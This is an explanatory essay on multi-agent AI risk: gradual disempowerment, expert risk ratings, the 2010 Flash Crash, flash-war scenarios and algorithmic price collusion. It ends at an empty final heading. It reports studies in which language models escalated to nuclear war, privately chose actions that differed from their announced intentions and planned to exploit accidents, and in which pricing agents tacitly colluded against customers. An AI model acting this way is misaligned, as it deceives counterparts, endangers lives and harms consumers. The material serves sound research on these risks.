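| Revenue from company profits | 20 | 180 |
| Share of revenue lost if people's taxable income falls by a quarter | 20% | 2.5% |
| Share of revenue lost if company profits fall by a quarter | 5% | 22.5% |

Before automation, a government that closed its universities and so cut people's earnings by a quarter would lose a fifth of its revenue. After automation, the closures would barely affect its revenue, but it would now have to take companies seriously when they threatened to leave.

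The government could use its new wealth to pay everyone a monthly income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state when it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" because it solves an economic problem by relying more on the state, just when the state has less reason to serve its citizens.

Culture completes the feedback loop between company revenue and regulation. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying, advertising and media, and "Gradual Disempowerment" notes that businesses with heavy investments in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites. What voters read there affects which rules they support. Looser rules allow more automation, which shifts revenue further towards companies.

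Gradual disempowerment has the main features of a robust agent-agnostic process. A new finance minister would inherit the same budget, and a new chief executive would face the same competitors. A country that held back would keep its voters' influence but might fall behind countries that did not.

Each link could also work the other way. Voters with a secure income and plenty of free time might organise more effectively, and a public that disliked AI-made news might demand stricter rules. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions can pass on good influence as well as bad. They argue only that nothing guarantees the good kind, and they do not estimate how strong the links are. One reader of the online post of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and mentioned rentier states as one of the few examples it gave.

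Rentier states get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. According to the research that Kulveit and colleagues cite, people in these states participate less in politics, and rulers use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a state's money does not by itself determine whether it stays democratic. Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still do the country's work and pay taxes.

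### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have been able to recover from terrible governments because those governments still needed them. That dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet their basic needs. Strikes, mutinies and mass refusal to pay taxes work by withdrawing cooperation, so they achieve little against a state that can do without it, especially if the state can use AI surveillance to predict a protest and break it up before it grows.

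Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. An official reviewing an automated decision might need another AI system to understand it. "Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that human flourishing takes a lot of land, energy and materials, so people without any influence might eventually lose the means to survive, and the gradual process could end in extinction.

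*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which such a loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. It is not enough for an AI system to do work that people once did. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why familiar remedies would weaken, but their argument falls short of this test because they don't show that no new remedies would appear. For instance, two rival AI-run states might each seek support from the other's population, which would make people useful again.

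"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people can still change course. It proposes tracking how much of national output comes from AI, taxing that income, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But it says limits on AI will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. It concludes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

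### Would aligned advisers be enough?

One critic in the online debate thought gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem if each AI system were wise and aligned with the person it served. People could ask their systems where things were heading. The critic expected an AI adviser to warn people if a proposed way of running a government would leave them powerless, and expected people to then choose something else.

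The critic allowed an exception for problems that people can solve only together, which covers much of the argument. Two neighbouring governments, for example, could end up like the company boards in Critch's reply to Christiano. Honest advisers might tell both that automating the civil service would reduce their voters' power, but both might go ahead for fear of falling behind. The advisers might help them negotiate a treaty, but only if both governments wanted one.

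A supporter of the paper imagined an honest system that offers to build its own successor but warns that it has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A company under pressure might accept those odds. If ten companies did so independently, the chance that all ten successors were aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Supporters also ask whom the advisers would serve. One doubted that today's systems are aligned with individual users at all, or that developers seriously aim for this. An adviser aligned with a tax office would help that office instead. The critic agreed that aligning every system with an institution's mission would cause trouble, so the two sides disagree partly about what kind of alignment developers will achieve.

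*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) questions whether advice is safe merely because the user makes the decision. It models a system that can only talk. The system's influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before release might show that no single answer can do much harm, but the user may check the hundredth answer far less carefully than the first. The result weakens any assurance based on the system's lack of direct power. It weakens the critic's case less, because growing trust in a truly aligned adviser could be good.

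*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. Similarly, a patient who lets a good surgeon decide where to cut gives up a decision but is more likely to get what she wants. The comparison holds as long as people can still replace the AI systems they rely on, as the patient can change surgeons.

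Some researchers therefore hope to rely on corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that helps people correct and control it. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argued that corrigibility would solve exactly this problem, in response to the claim that technical plans alone cannot. Being able to correct the machines would remove one cause of permanent disempowerment, but someone with the authority to correct them would also have to want to. For example, a corrigible police system would obey the interior ministry, whose officials might not want to change anything.

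### Shares and votes without work

People might not need wages if they owned shares in the companies that replaced them, or if states taxed those companies on their behalf. Defenders of the paper reply that owning a share of the whole economy is harder than it sounds. An ordinary index fund holds only listed companies, so its owners would miss the growth of firms that stayed private. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Millidge that the English landed aristocracy was strong at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good example of relative but not absolute disempowerment, since many of the landowners stayed rich.

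*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers the same worry while defending a type of company that would let AI systems hold assets under a human owner. It points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also argues that the returns from automation must go somewhere, so critics should compare any arrangement with the alternatives.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote would be worth as much to people whose cooperation the state no longer needed, though they don't expect people to lose it. Pensioners are an awkward case for this view, because politicians court them even though most don't work, can't strike and will never serve in the army. But pensioners have working children, and the officials who pay their pensions expect to grow old themselves. A society in which almost nobody worked would lack some of those ties, and no existing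 country shows how much they matter.

### Time to adapt

A slow loss of control gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts it with an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, where the danger may become apparent only once it is too late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Strikes, new laws or a financial crash could interrupt it.

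"Gradual Disempowerment" answers that the institutions that would have to respond are under pressure themselves. It cites the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Critics can use the same example, because many countries did eventually restrict smoking. But tobacco companies never supplied most of a government's revenue, and the officials who regulated them had relatives who could get cancer.

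Pressure to adopt AI may matter well before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people actually use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with people working with AI assistants. For example, a newspaper whose reporters let an assistant choose their angles and write their drafts may win readers if it publishes faster than its rivals, even though its articles no longer reflect what its reporters think is important. Its rivals would then have a reason to copy it. This gives the cultural part of the argument a mechanism that researchers could look for now, by comparing what people produce with assistants to what they produce alone.

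### How 272 specialists rated the risks

A survey of specialists in AI risk offers some guidance on how seriously to take this risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

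The study covered 24 risks, and on most questions participants rated only those they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, as did $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first for a future without new AI-specific safeguards and then for one in which governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

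Two of the risks are directly relevant here. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people handing key decisions to AI and losing control over their lives. "Multi-agent risks" covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among interacting systems. Among the participants, 127 claimed expertise in the first risk and 109 in the second.

Neither risk was among the five most severe, so each had an average severity of at most 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. With practical safeguards, each had a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe, since every risk was at least 5% and only five others were above 10%. Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 18% for the concentration of power and wealth through AI.

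These figures are high for a five-year period, but they do not measure the chance of gradual disempowerment. The scenario spans several of the study's categories, including inequality, governance failure and the concentration of power, and much of it would happen after 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that the severity scale may suit sudden harms such as attacks better than gradual social change. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters.

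In the written comments, one participant chose loss of human agency as a top concern and suspected that multi-agent risks "could be a key mechanism" behind it. This participant expected millions of AI agents to produce patterns that nobody foresaw or intended, and expected people to become too dependent on the agents to switch them off and find the fault. The participant compared this to releasing an invasive species. Another saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks and thought that transparency and controls on individual systems could deal with many of the problems.

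The first comment is one person's suspicion, but it fills a gap in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which explains why institutions would adopt AI but gives much less detail on how the AI systems would affect one another. The comment also suggests looking for evidence in groups of interacting programs that people rely on, can't follow and hesitate to switch off, since these could exist long before any government stopped needing its taxpayers.

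## The 2010 Flash Crash and the danger of a flash war

Financial markets contained groups of interacting programs long before language models existed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, computerised trading in the United States drove prices down sharply and back up within 36 minutes. The exchange at the centre of the crash recorded which account made every trade, so researchers can follow the fall almost second by second. They also know exactly when the fall ended, because the exchange's software interrupted it.

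According to the regulators, the crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains preliminary findings from May 2010, a full report from September 2010 and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed every regular E-mini trade from the day of the crash and the three days before it. The regulators based part of their report on this analysis, so the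 two accounts are not independent.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Markets were nervous all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

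Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues use this name for 16 accounts that bought and sold all day, held few contracts at any time and traded far more often than anyone else. These accounts bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes and then tried to sell them. They sold many contracts to other high-frequency traders, who also wanted to sell. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total trading volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

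By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price of the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's software then stopped all trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

By then the trouble had spread to ordinary shares, partly because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

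### How falling prices drove buyers away

In a 2014 revision of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues explain how fast trading can turn a fall into a crash. Suppose buyers are waiting to buy only 100 more contracts at 1,000 points. High-frequency traders sell them 100 contracts and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75, the next price down. If others keep selling, the fast traders buy back what they sold and make $1,250 between them. The slower traders who bought at 1,000 hold contracts that are already worth less.

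On a calm day, this costs slower traders a little money. When prices are already falling, it can happen at one price after another. Market makers, who also trade all day for a living but react more slowly, then buy less or leave the market. That leaves fewer buy orders at each price, so the next sale pushes the price down further and drives away more buyers, in a feedback loop that amplifies the fall.

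The fund's program could make matters worse because it was set to sell faster when trading volume rose. If high-frequency traders passed 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would rise by 900, even though nobody had become more willing to hold the contracts.

The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure how much fast trading cost the market makers, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results. But they found that, on the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 sales before the price dropped. This fits the idea that high-frequency traders sold just ahead of a fall.

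### How much the particular traders mattered

Researchers cannot rerun the crash with different firms, but they can compare it with the three days before. Kirilenko and colleagues remark that a reader could not pick out the day of the crash from undated charts of the high-frequency traders' holdings. In the journal version of their paper, they found no significant change in how these holdings moved with the price as it fell, but the market makers' behaviour did change.

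The fast traders were therefore largely the same, and followed largely the same pattern, on the three ordinary days and on the day of the crash. On the day of the crash, they faced far more selling than they could absorb. The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the fund alone wanted to sell 75,000.

Other traders also took over part of the fast traders' role. On 6 May, the high-frequency accounts' share of the last 100 sales before each price drop fell from 55% to 39%, while the share of "opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that includes firms trading on price differences between markets, rose from 21% to 34%. This is some evidence that the process was agent-agnostic, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the 16 accounts, which accounted for more than a quarter of that day's volume and had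 also bought from the fund at the start. Some market makers withdrew during the crash, which left even fewer buyers.

### A large seller and a manipulator

The regulators' report identified the fund's order as the trigger, but the exchange disagreed. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a finance blog, quotes the exchange's reply that the fund had made less than 5% of all sales in the relevant period. CME Group, the exchange's owner, also told the regulators that its markets had functioned properly, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

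A small share of total sales can be a large share of the pressure on prices. By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the group of traders building large selling positions that day sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought. If the fund belonged to that group, as its order suggests, it accounted for about two-fifths of the group's net selling. High-frequency traders increased the total volume by passing contracts back and forth, which made the fund look less important.

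How the fund sold is also in dispute. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market-data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would sell immediately and only waited for buyers to come to it. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half of its orders were of the type that sells at whatever price is available.

The fund's selling method seems to have mattered more than its identity. The regulators' report describes an earlier occasion when the same fund sold as many contracts over more than five hours, using methods that took account of price and time, and the market did not crash. This is close to a controlled comparison because the seller was the same, the order was similar and the selling rule was different, although the market was also calmer on the earlier day.

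In 2015, the regulators also accused the futures trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash. CFTC (2015), the legal complaint against him, alleged that he used "layering", which means placing large orders with no intention of trading on them, so that others see more selling than there is. It alleged that he switched his layering program on and off to create temporary price swings, and made about $6.4 million from them on twelve example days. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such fake orders.

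Sarao's fake sell orders could have frightened buyers away on 6 May and made the market more fragile. But he used his program on many days, and only one of those days is known for a crash, so the program can't have been enough by itself. Chilton's conclusion that there was "no one culprit" fits the records better than blaming either the fund or Sarao alone. Both could still have contributed, since even a fragile market needs something to set off a crash.

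### Five seconds without a trade

The exchange's Stop Logic mechanism stopped the fall. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. When a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, Stop Logic pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but none can be carried out. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets a new price, and normal trading resumes.

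During the pause, no trader could gain by selling a few milliseconds before the others, and buyers had time to see the low price and respond. The exchange did not retrain, remove or identify any trader.

| | Fall, 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 | Recovery, 2:45:33 to 3:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in E-mini price | −5.1% | +6.4% |
| Net sales by traders building up selling positions | 83,599 contracts | 110,177 contracts |
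| Net purchases by traders building up buying positions | 49,665 contracts | 110,369 contracts |

The sellers sold even more during the recovery, though at a slightly slower rate per minute. The price rose because buyers now matched them. The fund's program apparently kept selling too. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program completed its order within 20 minutes, so it must have sold more than half of its contracts after the pause.

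The pause is an unusually clear example of a structural intervention, although a single event can't prove that it caused the recovery. The price may already have been low enough to attract buyers. But many individual shares, which had no shared pause of this kind, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Shares differ from futures in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports the view that the pause mattered.

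### Rules for the whole market

Regulators soon extended the idea to shares. Under a pilot scheme introduced in June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. CME urged other markets to adopt something like Stop Logic and agree on common price limits. From 2013, a broader system stopped shares from trading too far from their recent average price, and a separate rule paused the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7% in a day.

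The record since then is mixed. On 24 August 2015, the new limits caused almost 1,300 halts, yet some exchange-traded funds still traded for much less than the value of the shares they held. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% rule paused the market on four days. On one of them, 16 March, the index still closed down 12%.

A trading pause works best when prices fall because buyers are briefly missing. It can't reverse a fall that reflects bad news, and it shouldn't. Its benefits are also hard to measure, because we can't observe how far the price would have fallen without it. Rules for one market also don't protect another. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar sudden swing in US government bonds in October 2014.

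### Two warning systems and a false alarm

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a "flash war", a scenario named after the crash. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, each system will automatically destroy the enemy and its allies if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the second version, people monitor the systems' output, with public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. A malfunction misinforms one team, and the war that follows again kills everyone.

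Critch accepts that either war could be called an accident and that better sensors would make it less likely. But a malfunction kills everyone only because each country has promised to annihilate the other if attacked. Suppose each country's warning system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of producing a convincing false alarm. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Halving the error rate would reduce this to about 4.9%. If neither country were committed to answering an alarm with annihilation, the same errors might lead to nothing worse than a diplomatic complaint.

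The mutual threat is also harder to remove than a faulty sensor. A country that gives up its threat while its enemy keeps one may invite an attack, so each side has a reason to keep its own. Replacing the generals or the software doesn't change that. The threats may also prevent deliberate wars, so a country that removed them to avoid an accident might face a greater danger.

Critch's two versions too readily treat people and machines as interchangeable. A person can doubt an alarm or disobey an order. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. But governments may see such independence as a weakness. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because human control is weaker. Each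 country could then have a reason to remove the people who might stop the war.

### Language models in 21 nuclear crises

Payne tested how language models behave under such threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play, two at a time, the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

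In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then chose their actions simultaneously. Each model announced an intention but could privately choose a different action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only that side that it was an accident.

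| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident escalated a choice that was already extreme (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other). Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%) but ended in all-out war only in these two. This fits Critch's argument that a malfunction is most dangerous when the two sides are already close to war, though Payne's rules determined how far an accident could escalate the conflict.

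Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made opponents retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that included the use of tactical weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest move in any game was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

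The choice of model still mattered. When each model played against itself, all three pairs reached the nuclear level by the sixth turn, but Claude's game ended after seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted 40. The setting also mattered, especially for GPT-5.2. In games with no explicit deadline, it used nuclear weapons in about one game in six and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

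These figures don't predict what a government's system would do. There were only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three players. The models were trying to win, and Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may have encouraged recklessness. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against how people reason. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Rivera and colleagues had also found that several models tended to escalate in simpler scenarios. The studies all point toward escalation, but the rates depend heavily on the design of each game.

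### Why enemies can't simply pause

Every E-mini order passes through one exchange, which can halt trading for everyone at once. Traders accept this when they join. Two hostile states have no operator that can halt both their forces, so each would have to stop its own and trust the other to do the same, although it might not be able to check.

Waiting is also much more dangerous in a war. A trader who can't sell for five seconds may lose some money, but a government that waits after a missile warning may lose the weapons it would have used to retaliate. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades afterwards, as American exchanges did in 2010, but nobody can cancel a missile launch made in response to a false warning.

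Critch notes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace than a fast one. Governments can take steps in advance to give themselves more time. A country that keeps some of its missiles on submarines, where an enemy can't easily destroy them, can more safely wait for a second sensor to confirm an attack before responding. Two countries could also agree to keep their missiles off high alert, so that neither could launch within minutes. Both measures change the situation decision-makers face, whether they are people or programs. But more time alone may not be enough, since Claude escalated about as far in Payne's games without deadlines as in those with them.

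A direct line between the two leaders would help only if each believed the other. In Payne's games, some models that had escalated by accident planned to benefit from the mistake. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A leader told that the last strike was an accident has to consider that the sender may also be planning to benefit from it.

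## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Feedback between trading programs pushed prices away from their usual level for a few minutes in the Flash Crash, but feedback between pricing programs can hold prices steady at a high level for as long as the programs run. Economists have recreated this process in simulated markets, where they can swap the sellers and rerun events as often as they like.

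### Why neither shop cuts its price

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost $1.00 each to supply. At the competitive price, neither shop could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both shops would choose, because it brings the highest total profit. In a model economists often use for this problem, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. With 100 potential customers each round, each shop earns $22.29 a round at the competitive price and $33.75 at the monopoly price.

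If both charge $1.92, each could gain by undercutting the other. A shop that drops to $1.66 for one round earns about $41, while its rival's profit falls to about $20. But the rival can cut its own price in the next round. If both then charged $1.47 forever, the first shop would have gained about $7 once and would lose about $11 in every later round. The cut pays only if

7.4 > 11.5 × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

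where *δ*, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. This is true only when *δ* is below about 0.39, so a reasonably patient shop will leave its price alone.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without communication or agreement. If one seller undercuts the others, they punish it by cutting their own prices, which makes undercutting unprofitable, and prices rise again. This control loop arises from the interaction between sellers, as competition arises from the interaction between companies in Critch's Production Web. High prices alone don't prove that the loop exists, because sellers may be bad at setting prices.

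### A forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn such a loop by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values. Each row of the table stands for a situation, here the two prices charged in the previous round, and each column for a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After every round, the program updates one entry. In the main experiment, the rule was

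new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

The 0.95 is the discount factor. At first the program picks prices at random so that it tries them all. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in its table. Random choices gradually become rarer, and after a million rounds only about 2% of choices are random. The two programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

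Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each of which normally lasted until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level, though rarely as high as a monopolist's. To measure the extra profit, the study used the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when sellers earn only the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. The average was about 0.85. In the market with 100 customers, this corresponds to a profit of about $32.02 per seller:

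(32.02 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.73 ÷ 11.46 ≈ 0.85

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let the other respond. When both had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

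After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Prices that were merely drifting back to their old level would have started to rise at once, so this pattern is good evidence of punishment. The programs also priced almost competitively when the researchers removed their memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible starting points, so the process was very robust by the definition that Critch's idea requires.

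The collusion depended partly on which programs were paired. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs learned to collude in less than a tenth of the original learning time, and the profit gain recovered to a somewhat lower level than before.

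Adding sellers weakened the process but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The process weakened more when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random. The gain then fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let researchers look for the same effect outside a simulation. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. They found that most happened around the time the software became common.

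A station might adopt software because its profits were already changing, which would make the software's effect look larger than it was. To reduce this problem, the study used adoption decisions by a brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any single station.

In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues estimate that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by 9% at stations with local competitors but not at stations without them. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents.

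The comparison between one adopter and two works like a replacement test. Neither a single adopter nor a station with no competitors benefited from the software. Both should have if it helped simply by predicting demand better, so the effect seems to depend on how the programs react to each other. But the researchers never saw the programs, and they know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company broke competition law.

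### Language models and the fear of a price war

Q-learning programs need a very long time to learn, but language models are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received the prices and its own sales from up to 100 past rounds, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the rival was also a program.

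The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. One repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more of the product. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to a monopolist's. When asked whether lower prices usually sell more, GPT-4 answered yes in all 20 trials with the first version too, so the harmless-looking change in wording had affected prices by shifting the agent's focus rather than by giving it new information.

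Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices by resetting the market to an earlier round and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had originally, by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. The notes therefore influenced the prices, although each replacement also erased everything else the agent had written.

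The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker than it is for Q-learning. When the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower with the first instructions and about a fifth of a cent lower with the second. These figures describe ordinary price movements, so they don't show how the agents would respond to a large, sudden cut like the one Calvano and colleagues imposed.

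In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first instructions. The agents still did not compete. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of about 43%.

Language models can also collude on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of each of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them, again without communicating.

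### What happens when the sellers change

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started with two copies of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, as the sellers and then varied them. A "patient" agent was told to value future profits at a discount factor of 0.95, while a "short-sighted" one was told to consider only the current round. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

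| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one built on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that kept learning | $1.58* | 8% |
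| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51* | 3% |

\* Prices never settled, so this is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

Differences in patience or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two equal models. An agent that could not see its rival's prices could not detect undercutting, so it could not punish it.

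The percentages for three or more sellers may understate how far prices are above the competitive level, because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price normally falls as more sellers compete. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculates a competitive price of about $1.33 for a four-seller version of the same standard market. If the two markets are otherwise alike, a price of $1.63 is about 23% too high, not 11%, and adding a fourth seller protected customers less than the table suggests.

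Lee's own experiment, from October 2026, varied the models more widely. It used inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, and placed four sellers in each market for 200 rounds. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and others had one copy of each of the four. Each combination had 20 runs.

In markets with four copies of the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT markets captured none of the extra profit, which would look like competition if profit gain were the only measure. But GPT's prices had drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying.

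These results don't fit a fully agent-agnostic process, since replacing every seller with another model changed the outcome greatly. Replacing only some sellers was a much less reliable way to reduce collusion. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than their models' behavior in single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. A regulator who made half the shops in a town switch to different software could therefore raise prices.

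Gemini, the model that raised the price, earned the least of the three colluding models when they shared a market, because the others charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Punishment was therefore inconsistent in these markets, and prices may have stayed high partly because Gemini often did not respond when rivals took its customers. This feedback is weaker than that in Calvano's experiment, and a seller who noticed the losses might well replace the software.

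### How artificial are these markets?

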